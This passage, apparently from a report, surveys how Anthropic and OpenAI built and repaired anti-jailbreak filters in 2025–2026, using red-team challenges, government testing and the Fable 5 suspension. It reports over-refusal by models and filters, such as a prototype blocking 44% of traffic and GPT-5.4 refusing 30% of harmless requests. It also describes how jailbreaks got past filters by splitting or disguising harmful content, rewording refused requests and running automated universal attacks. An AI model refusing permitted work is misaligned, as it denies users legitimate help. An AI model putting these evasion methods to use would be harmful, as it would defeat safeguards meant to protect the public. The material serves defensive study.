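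Anthropic first tested a prototype in which both filters were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. Through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, it invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000 hours".

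An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions by that standard, though nine covered more than six. When the researchers required the full detail, no report covered more than five. Many of the best reports scored well by making the question vaguer or the answer longer, which met the automatic grader's standard without producing much useful information.

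One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. The team found a fault in the software around the filter, which had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter flagged an answer. The filter itself had worked, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product. But the test provided a rare comparison of safety training and filters on the same attacks. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and ran them against different combinations of defences.

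| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Safety training removed about an eighth of the successes, and the filters removed nearly all the rest. The comparison somewhat favors the filters. Participants often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters, which probably explains why even a model with no safety training gave enough detail only 16% of the time. A system that refuses 44% of traffic will also stop many attacks by accident. However, the team later built better filters for the same subjects, which refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through even fewer of these attacks. Nobody had attacked the better filters directly, so attacks designed for them may succeed more often.

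### The version for a real product

To reduce refusals, the team wrote a much longer list of permitted content, generated more data and chose new thresholds. It also based the filters on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. The best-known figures come from a version that covered only chemical weapons.

| Measure | Result with the filters |
|---|---|
| Success of 10,000 generated jailbreaks | 4.4%, down from 86% |
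| Extra refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra refusals on users' chemistry questions | 3.4 percentage points |
| False positives on graduate-level chemistry questions | 26% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% |

The generated jailbreaks included disguises that the team had kept out of the training data and others that it had designed to get past filters. The 86% success rate was against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its normal safety training.

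The team measured ordinary refusals on 5,000 conversations, so an increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 conversations. Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase was not statistically significant. The filters had a larger effect on users' chemistry questions, nearly doubling the refusal rate from 3.6%. A chemist asking graduate-level questions would have been blocked about one time in four. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

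The input filter accounted for about 97% of the extra running cost because it reads far more text than the output filter, and the price per token read is the same for both. In a sample of real traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long, since it can include documents and earlier messages, while the average answer was about 600. The 23.7% extra cost is an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices, and it would change with the length of conversations and the price of the model behind the filter.

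### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week, starting on February 3. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's post, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

For the first five days, no participant got the model to answer all eight questions. Four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

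Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also kept the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the filters and updated them after a successful jailbreak, much as *Rapid Response* had proposed. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week.

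Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues' case for the goal rests on the number of steps in making a weapon. A novice needs correct and detailed help with nearly all of them. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $s$, then

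$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = s^n$$

They assumed that $s$ is 0.95 with an unprotected model. For the protected one, they took their most successful participant, who got full detail on six of the ten questions, and assumed half the detail on the others. A half-detailed answer gives a 50% chance of completing the step, so

$$s = 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

| Steps | Unprotected model | Protected model |
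|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

On these assumptions, a partial jailbreak is nearly useless for a long project. The researchers stress that the model is only an illustration. Real steps depend on one another, and someone who fails at a step can ask what went wrong. The first row also supports Willison's objection, because if one or two answers are enough to do harm, the filters do little to stop an attacker who can get most of the answers.

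### Why more examples were not enough

Anthropic deployed the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company said it expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to keep improving the system.

Some of the most useful attacks came from two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic gave their testers versions of the model with and without safeguards, descriptions of how the filters worked, and the filters' scores. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found individually. After one universal jailbreak, the company decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of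 attacks.

The reason was a design flaw. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers could break up or disguise harmful material so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful when a filter checked each one separately.

More training data cannot fully solve this. The same answer can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another because of what the user wrote earlier, and a filter that receives only the answer has to give it the same score in both. For the first version, Anthropic had trained the input filter to block requests that would make the answer unreadable on its own, but that helped only when the request revealed the user's plan.

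The disguises also made the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A jailbreak that makes the model this much worse at science is less useful for building a weapon. But the gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a disguise that reduced accuracy even less.

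### One filter for the whole exchange

The first change was to replace the two filters with a single one, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, that checks the answer together with the request. The team took the kind of input filter it already had and, without any special training, ran it on the whole conversation, including the answer as the model wrote it. Any improvement therefore came from giving the filter more text.

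Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the new design got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

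The rate of successful attacks fell by about half, but there were so few successes that chance could explain much of the drop. If the two designs had been equally hard to break, a gap at least this wide would have appeared about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers did not think this mattered much. The argument from missing information is a better reason to believe the new design is stronger.

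The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, because it used a Haiku-sized model to check the answers. A smaller model had checked them before.

### Using the main model's own activity

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so checking each one thoroughly wastes money. The team therefore added a cheaper filter that checks everything first and passes anything suspicious to the thorough one. Because the cheaper filter does not block anything itself, its false alarms use some extra computing but do not annoy users, and the developer can set it to be very sensitive. In the first version, it cost a third as much as the thorough filter and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The newer thorough filter alone accounted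 for a threefold saving.

Then they replaced the cheap filter with something that costs almost nothing. A linear probe takes the activations that the main model computes for each token, multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z = w \cdot a + b$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A high $z$ means the exchange is probably harmful. The main model has to compute $a$ anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, using Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example, that a probe on the large model needs about 377,000 operations per token and a separate small filter needs 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

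The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often has a harmless beginning. A probe trained on these labels without adjustment would learn to give every such beginning a middling score. The team weighted the training toward the places where the probe's score was highest, so that the probe could score the beginning as harmless without being penalized. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set off the filter. Both changes reduced the number of attacks that got through.

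In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{filter}}$$

The probe and filter together did better than either alone in tests on about 7,000 attack exchanges. They tended to make different mistakes, while two filters of different sizes made more similar ones. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers.

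The probe ties the filter more closely to the main model. The first version's filters could in principle work with any model, but a probe works only with activations from the model it was trained on. A developer that retrains or replaces its main model will probably have to train a new probe. This should take little compute, since the probe needed only about a quarter of the training data and the researchers could train several at once.

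### What the January 2026 results show

Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. Cunningham and colleagues compare all four designs, with the computation used by the old one set at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic blocked |
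|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then thorough filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computing. Anthropic says the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. When the filter adds so little, a developer has little reason to limit it to its most dangerous models or customers.

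For ordinary users, the final design blocked about a third fewer requests than the old one: 0.05%, compared with 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design on real traffic. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper, which came from those 19 or so conversations and from a filter with different rules. The two designs in between blocked less than the final one. The probe on its own also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, so scientists may not have benefited. Still, the final design blocked only 500 requests in a million, including any that deserved to be blocked.

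Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. After 30 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning one that got answers to at least six of the eight questions. Willison wanted Anthropic to count this kind of partial success.

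Anthropic's prototype had already allowed no universal jailbreaks a year earlier, over more hours of testing, but it refused 44% of traffic. CNAS nonetheless describes the January 2026 result as a first for Anthropic's method. The new system was the first to get that result with a filter that ordinary users would hardly notice. The drop from 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts to 1 in 198,000 could be due to chance, since two equally strong systems would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time.

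Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is attacking. The paid attackers found none for the third design in the table either, but experts outside the rewards programme found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### An update and a redesign compared

| | Updating a filter | Redesigning it |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Rules, training examples or thresholds | What the filter receives, how many filters there are, how their scores combine |
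| What it can fix | Content or disguises missing from the training data | Attacks that the old filter could not recognise from the text it received |
| Work involved | Generating data, retraining, testing | All of that, plus new software in the live service and new rounds of human attacks |
| Main model's weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Sangfor can finish an update in a day, not counting its release review. Anthropic has not said how long its redesign took, but ten months passed between the public challenge and the trial of the final system, and the company's post about the government testers shows that the restructuring had begun by September 2025. Attackers made almost 1.7 million attempts on the four designs. The redesign did more than close a gap, since most of the work on the later designs went into reducing the computation the filter needs.

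A developer can ask whether a person could recognise the attack from only what the filter receives. If so, more examples should help the filter; otherwise they won't, and it needs access to other information.

### The challenge of February 2026

On February 17, 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

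UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that Anthropic confirmed this was the first fully automated attack of its kind that it knew of to succeed against the filters, and that the result would have counted as universal in its rewards programme. UK AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both developed measures against it.

The institute also said the result may matter less for ordinary misuse because the attack took months of research to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed the filters to stop people with less skill and less time. UK AISI describes the system it broke as the one that had withstood 3,700 hours of human attacks. That figure comes from the 2025 challenge, so the attack might have done somewhat better or worse against the final design.

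The attack is a general procedure rather than a single prompt, so a developer cannot block it by adding one example to the training data. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot tell whether a flagged request is an isolated false alarm or part of a long series of attempts. The attack on Anthropic's filters took about 660,000 queries. UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that on a standard OpenAI account, so many blocked requests would probably have got the attacker banned.

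## OpenAI's safeguards after outside testing, 2025 to 2026

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, nine months before it published its automated attack on the GPT-5 filter. OpenAI describes many of these tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It usually reports that it fixed the jailbreaks, but often doesn't say whether it retrained the model or updated the filters.

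### The layers around ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing risks of severe harm, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

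The safeguards had four parts.

1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. On dual-use topics, which matter to both medicine and weapons, it trained the model never to give detailed, actionable help.
2. Two filters, which OpenAI calls monitors, checked every conversation. A fast classifier decided whether a text was about biology. If it was, a reasoning model judged how dangerous the text was and whether the user could see it. The filters covered the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.
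3. Automated systems and human experts looked for users trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI banned such users and could report extreme cases to the police.
4. A repair team collected reports of jailbreaks from social media, from ChatGPT agent's own traffic and from outside researchers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. For each jailbreak, the team could reproduce it, check that the filters had missed it, patch them, update the rules and tests, and decide whether the model needed retraining.

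OpenAI tested the first two parts separately. In the table, recall is the share of relevant texts that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are relevant.

| Safeguard | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Prompts from biology experts trying to break it | 87.9% safe answers |
| Model training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers |
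| Topic classifier | Texts representing ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Earlier successful jailbreaks and borderline cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

About a third of the content the reasoning monitor flagged was acceptable, though OpenAI had chosen difficult examples on purpose. OpenAI set the filters to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses.

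A harmful answer reaches the user only if both the model and the filters fail:

$$P(\text{harmful answer gets through}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filters miss it} \mid \text{model fails})$$

The model failed on 12.1% of the experts' prompts. If the two filters' mistakes were independent of the model's and of each other's, the filters would catch about 80% of those failures ($0.96 \times 0.838$), and 2.4% of the prompts would succeed. If every prompt that got past the model also got past the filters, 12.1% would succeed. The tests used different prompts, so this is only a rough range, but it shows why a developer wants its safeguards to make different mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for a later model, the company kept the model's biology training separate from the classifiers' training for this reason.

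FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that got past some but not all of the safeguards. It warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

OpenAI also sent two days of testers' traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active tester, and staff banned their accounts. This matters because OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, giving the company time to notice.

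### Where the 2025 fixes went

Sixteen experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 reports about ChatGPT agent before its release. Sixteen of the reports exceeded the company's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem "via moderation or product changes" or decided, after a manual review, that its rules allowed the content. As OpenAI describes them, these fixes did not change the model's weights. The experts also reported 25 cases where the system was too cautious.

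UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven but did not explain how in the system card. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the wider project in more detail. That project also covered GPT-5 and produced more than a dozen reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's software, others to change how its rules were enforced, and others to train the classifiers further. OpenAI does not mention retraining the main model among these fixes, although it may have used the attacks to train later models.

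Some of the weaknesses were faults in the product's configuration that let harmful text in or out without triggering the filters. More training examples would not have helped, because the filters never acted on that text. Anthropic's testers had found a similar fault in the software around its prototype.

OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI says how long only one fix took, which it made after tests by CAISI, the American government body. CAISI found two ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with a prompt injection to take control of the agent's computer session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but they were software bugs rather than jailbreaks, so the speed is a poor guide to how long it takes to retrain a filter or a model.

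OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get an ordinary user banned. OpenAI had turned off bans for UK AISI's testers and had shown them its internal rules and the reasoning monitor's chain of thought, the text the monitor generates while reaching a decision.

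### Safe completions

OpenAI changed the aim of its safety training in August 2025 with the GPT-5 models, all of which use what it calls safe completions. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request or refuse it. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer itself is safe and teaches the model to help as much as it can within that limit. For example, a user who asks about growing a dangerous virus might get an explanation of the general biology but no laboratory instructions. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT agent in a similar way on dual-use topics.

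This should help against jailbreaks that make a request look innocent. Putting a question in the past tense may hide the user's purpose, but detailed instructions in the answer are just as dangerous. The model still has to recognise that they are dangerous, and a jailbreak can interfere with that too.

Refusing every sensitive request no longer counts as success under this aim, so a developer has to measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI published figures for both from tests of several later models on biology requests, run without the models' filters.

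| Model's response | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, on the most severe requests | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe, on dual-use requests | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| No unnecessary refusal, on harmless requests | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 gave the safest answers but refused about 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1% of them and was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added training data on the kinds of request that earlier models had refused too often or too rarely. Retraining can therefore remove most false refusals with a small loss of safety. The table doesn't isolate the effect of safe completions, because it includes no model trained without them.

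A developer that also filters its model's answers may be more willing to accept that trade-off. OpenAI does not give this as its reason, but it expects its classifiers to catch some of the model's harmful answers.

### The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, with safeguards for cybersecurity as well as biology. The cyber filters had the same design as those for ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model blocked dangerous answers. OpenAI had extended the cyber filters to block large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities and attempts to combine several vulnerabilities into one attack, unless the user belonged to a programme for verified security professionals.

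The biology safeguards mostly worked as OpenAI intended. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), experts who kept trying could get harmful answers from the model itself, but the reasoning monitor detected the most important jailbreaks.

The cyber safeguards did worse. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns.

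OpenAI then made "several updates to the safeguard stack". It uses "safeguard stack" to mean all of its protections, including the model's training, so the updates may or may not have included retraining. Some indirect evidence suggests that at least part of the fix was made outside the model's weights. Private testing companies were attacking the same safeguards, and OpenAI says their work confirmed that later "safety policy configurations" resisted earlier jailbreaks better. A developer can usually change a configuration without retraining the main model.

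How quickly OpenAI made the updates is also uncertain. CNAS dates UK AISI's discovery to April, and OpenAI reported the updates on April 23, so if CNAS is right, they took about three weeks at most. But CNAS may have used the month the result became public, in which case OpenAI could have had longer.

UK AISI, which had found the universal jailbreak, could not confirm that the fix worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could check the fix, though it may still have worked. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks from the private companies' tests, but this is OpenAI's own result and covers only attacks found by other testers.

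CNAS cites this case, along with UK AISI's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, as evidence that jailbreaks have become easier to find. It argues that developers often respond by making their safeguards so strict that they block harmless requests too.

### New filters for GPT-5.6

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra were given activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity as it generates text. Anthropic had tested a similar kind of filter on Claude the previous winter.

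1. The classifier looks for patterns of activity suggesting that the model is about to write something harmful.
2. If it finds one, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content really is harmful.
4. The system then either blocks the answer or carries on sending it.

If the second check is right, a false alarm from the classifier causes only a pause. OpenAI has to train a separate classifier for each model, as Anthropic does with its probe.

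OpenAI also retrained the model. On a cyber safety test drawn partly from real conversations, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules fell from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 to 92.8% for GPT-5.5, then rose to 98.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test included harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so it measured general behaviour more than resistance to jailbreaks.

The company then used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Sangfor retrained its filter in 48 chip-hours, on faster chips. The two systems are very different in size, but the comparison suggests that finding attacks on a leading model can take far more computing than training a filter to block them.

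To test the best jailbreak from this search, OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take an agent hundreds of steps.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the early safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability to do the work, unlike the disguises that had made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. But the early safeguards already stopped most attempts.

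Long tasks give a filter many chances to notice an attack. If it has a probability $q$ of blocking each step, and one block ends the task, an attacker completes $m$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{task completed}) = (1-q)^m$$

With a hypothetical $q$ of only 1%, an attacker would complete a 200-step task about 13% of the time. With a $q$ of 2%, the attacker would succeed less than 2% of the time. The true figures would be higher because real steps resemble one another, so a disguise that gets past the filter once is more likely to do so again.

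The drop from 10% to 0% applies to the jailbreak OpenAI was trying to fix. OpenAI calls the changes "additional mitigations" and does not specify whether it changed the model or the filters. An attacker who searched for jailbreaks again with the fixes in place might succeed more often, as Google found with Gemini.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system after each one. In every round up to the release, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. The jailbreaks left the model's abilities intact, and some worked on long tasks such as developing an attack on a piece of software. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

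UK AISI had much more help than a criminal would. It could read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought and the exact wording of the rules, and immediately see how the classifiers labelled each text. An outsider would probably need more than a few hours to do the same. Even so, fixing the jailbreaks one at a time did not block the general approach.

Biology had looked more encouraging a year earlier, when UK AISI found universal attacks increasingly hard to develop. Cyber misuse may be harder to filter because OpenAI lets ordinary users find and fix vulnerabilities in code, and attackers can ask the same questions. On deliberately difficult examples, the complete filter system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology content but 80.6% of the high-risk cyber content. This is weak evidence that cyber is harder to filter, since the two sets of examples differ.

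The private testing companies began work on June 3, and OpenAI says it had dealt with everything they found by the release on July 9, so those repairs took at most 36 days. OpenAI also continues its automated attacks after release and has a team to respond to new reports.

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure includes harmless requests that look suspicious, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards hinder legitimate users. In ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, users can easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

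### Retraining for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI states that its main improvements for GPT-5.6 were to the system around the model, and that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it invested further in the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. This is the clearest case of OpenAI attributing a stronger defence against jailbreaks to changes in the model's weights.

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate of attacks on the model alone therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four fifths. As with Gemini 2.5, this reduction may not hold for attacks adapted to the new model.

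OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacking models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly in the comparison. But half of the prompts came from a separate attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could read its answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI had kept those attackers out of the training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. These results suggest that the protection carries over to some new attacks, though OpenAI built both the attacks and the defence.

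The training uses automated attackers, as does OpenAI's repair loop for ChatGPT Atlas. One of these attackers, GPT-Red, also produces prompt injections for Astra's training. On OpenAI's own test of resistance to instructions hidden in outside material, Astra scored 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. If this is also true in ordinary use, the new training avoided the trade-off seen in the early fine-tuning experiments. But these tests cover the model without its production filters, so users of the full product may still have more requests blocked.

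Astra came eight weeks after GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections, which included measures to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was due to training against jailbreaks.

OpenAI also changed its filters. For users it considers high risk, it expanded the context that its monitoring systems review, so that they can catch misuse spread over several conversations. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking models. A round-the-clock response team investigates newly reported jailbreaks. OpenAI has not said how that team decides between patching a filter and retraining Astra.

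### Different limits for different users

OpenAI's September 3 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the public version will help with secure code review and fixing vulnerabilities but will refuse more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates that a vulnerability is real. Defenders write these programs to check which problems need urgent repair, so the restriction affects legitimate work. OpenAI expected the first safeguards to be more inconvenient than it ultimately intends.

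At that time, the company planned to introduce less restrictive safeguards in the following weeks through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. These would let users test vulnerabilities with proof-of-concept exploits and analyse malware. A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first.

OpenAI has loosened its safeguards for selected users by changing either the filters or the model's weights. Verified security professionals could use GPT-5.6 with more permissive filters, which still blocked the most dangerous requests. OpenAI also trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse fewer high-risk, dual-use requests, and offers it for authorised security testing. In the launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI promised looser safeguards but did not specify which method it would use.

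Separate limits for public and trusted accounts let a developer tighten the public filters after a jailbreak without taking the same functions away from every defender. This depends on keeping attackers out of the trusted accounts, so OpenAI checks users' identities and requires individual members to turn on additional account security to keep their access to its most capable cyber models.

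## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: a model withdrawn and returned with a new filter

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives some users looser limits than others. In June 2026 it released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the US government restricted both, because researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the models, trained a new filter and brought Fable 5 back in under three weeks.

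| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5, with the new filter |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces a less restrictive biology filter |
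| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, with a less restrictive cyber filter |

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had given the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders and infrastructure providers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. To release its successor, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, Anthropic added filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). When a filter flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the filters lifted.

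Because the filters are separate from the weights, Anthropic can apply them to public accounts and lift them for defenders. If it had instead relied on training the model to refuse risky cyber requests, it would have needed a second model for defenders, like OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The drawback is that anyone who completely defeats Fable 5's safeguards gains access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes a test in which models try to write working exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its protections removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's launch tests of cyberattack skills, but nobody tried to get past its filters in those tests.

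Before the launch, outsiders in a reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a short first round of testing. CNAS, citing the model's system card, reports that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The CNAS report and Anthropic's statement can both be true, depending on how many kinds of request a technique must unblock to count as universal.

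Security specialists disagreed about the safeguards from the start. Some warned that they might be too weak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Others dismissed them as overkill, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

### The bypass and the withdrawal

The bypass came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused. According to Anthropic, the model then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

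Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with senior officials on June 11, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on several outlets' coverage. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

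The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

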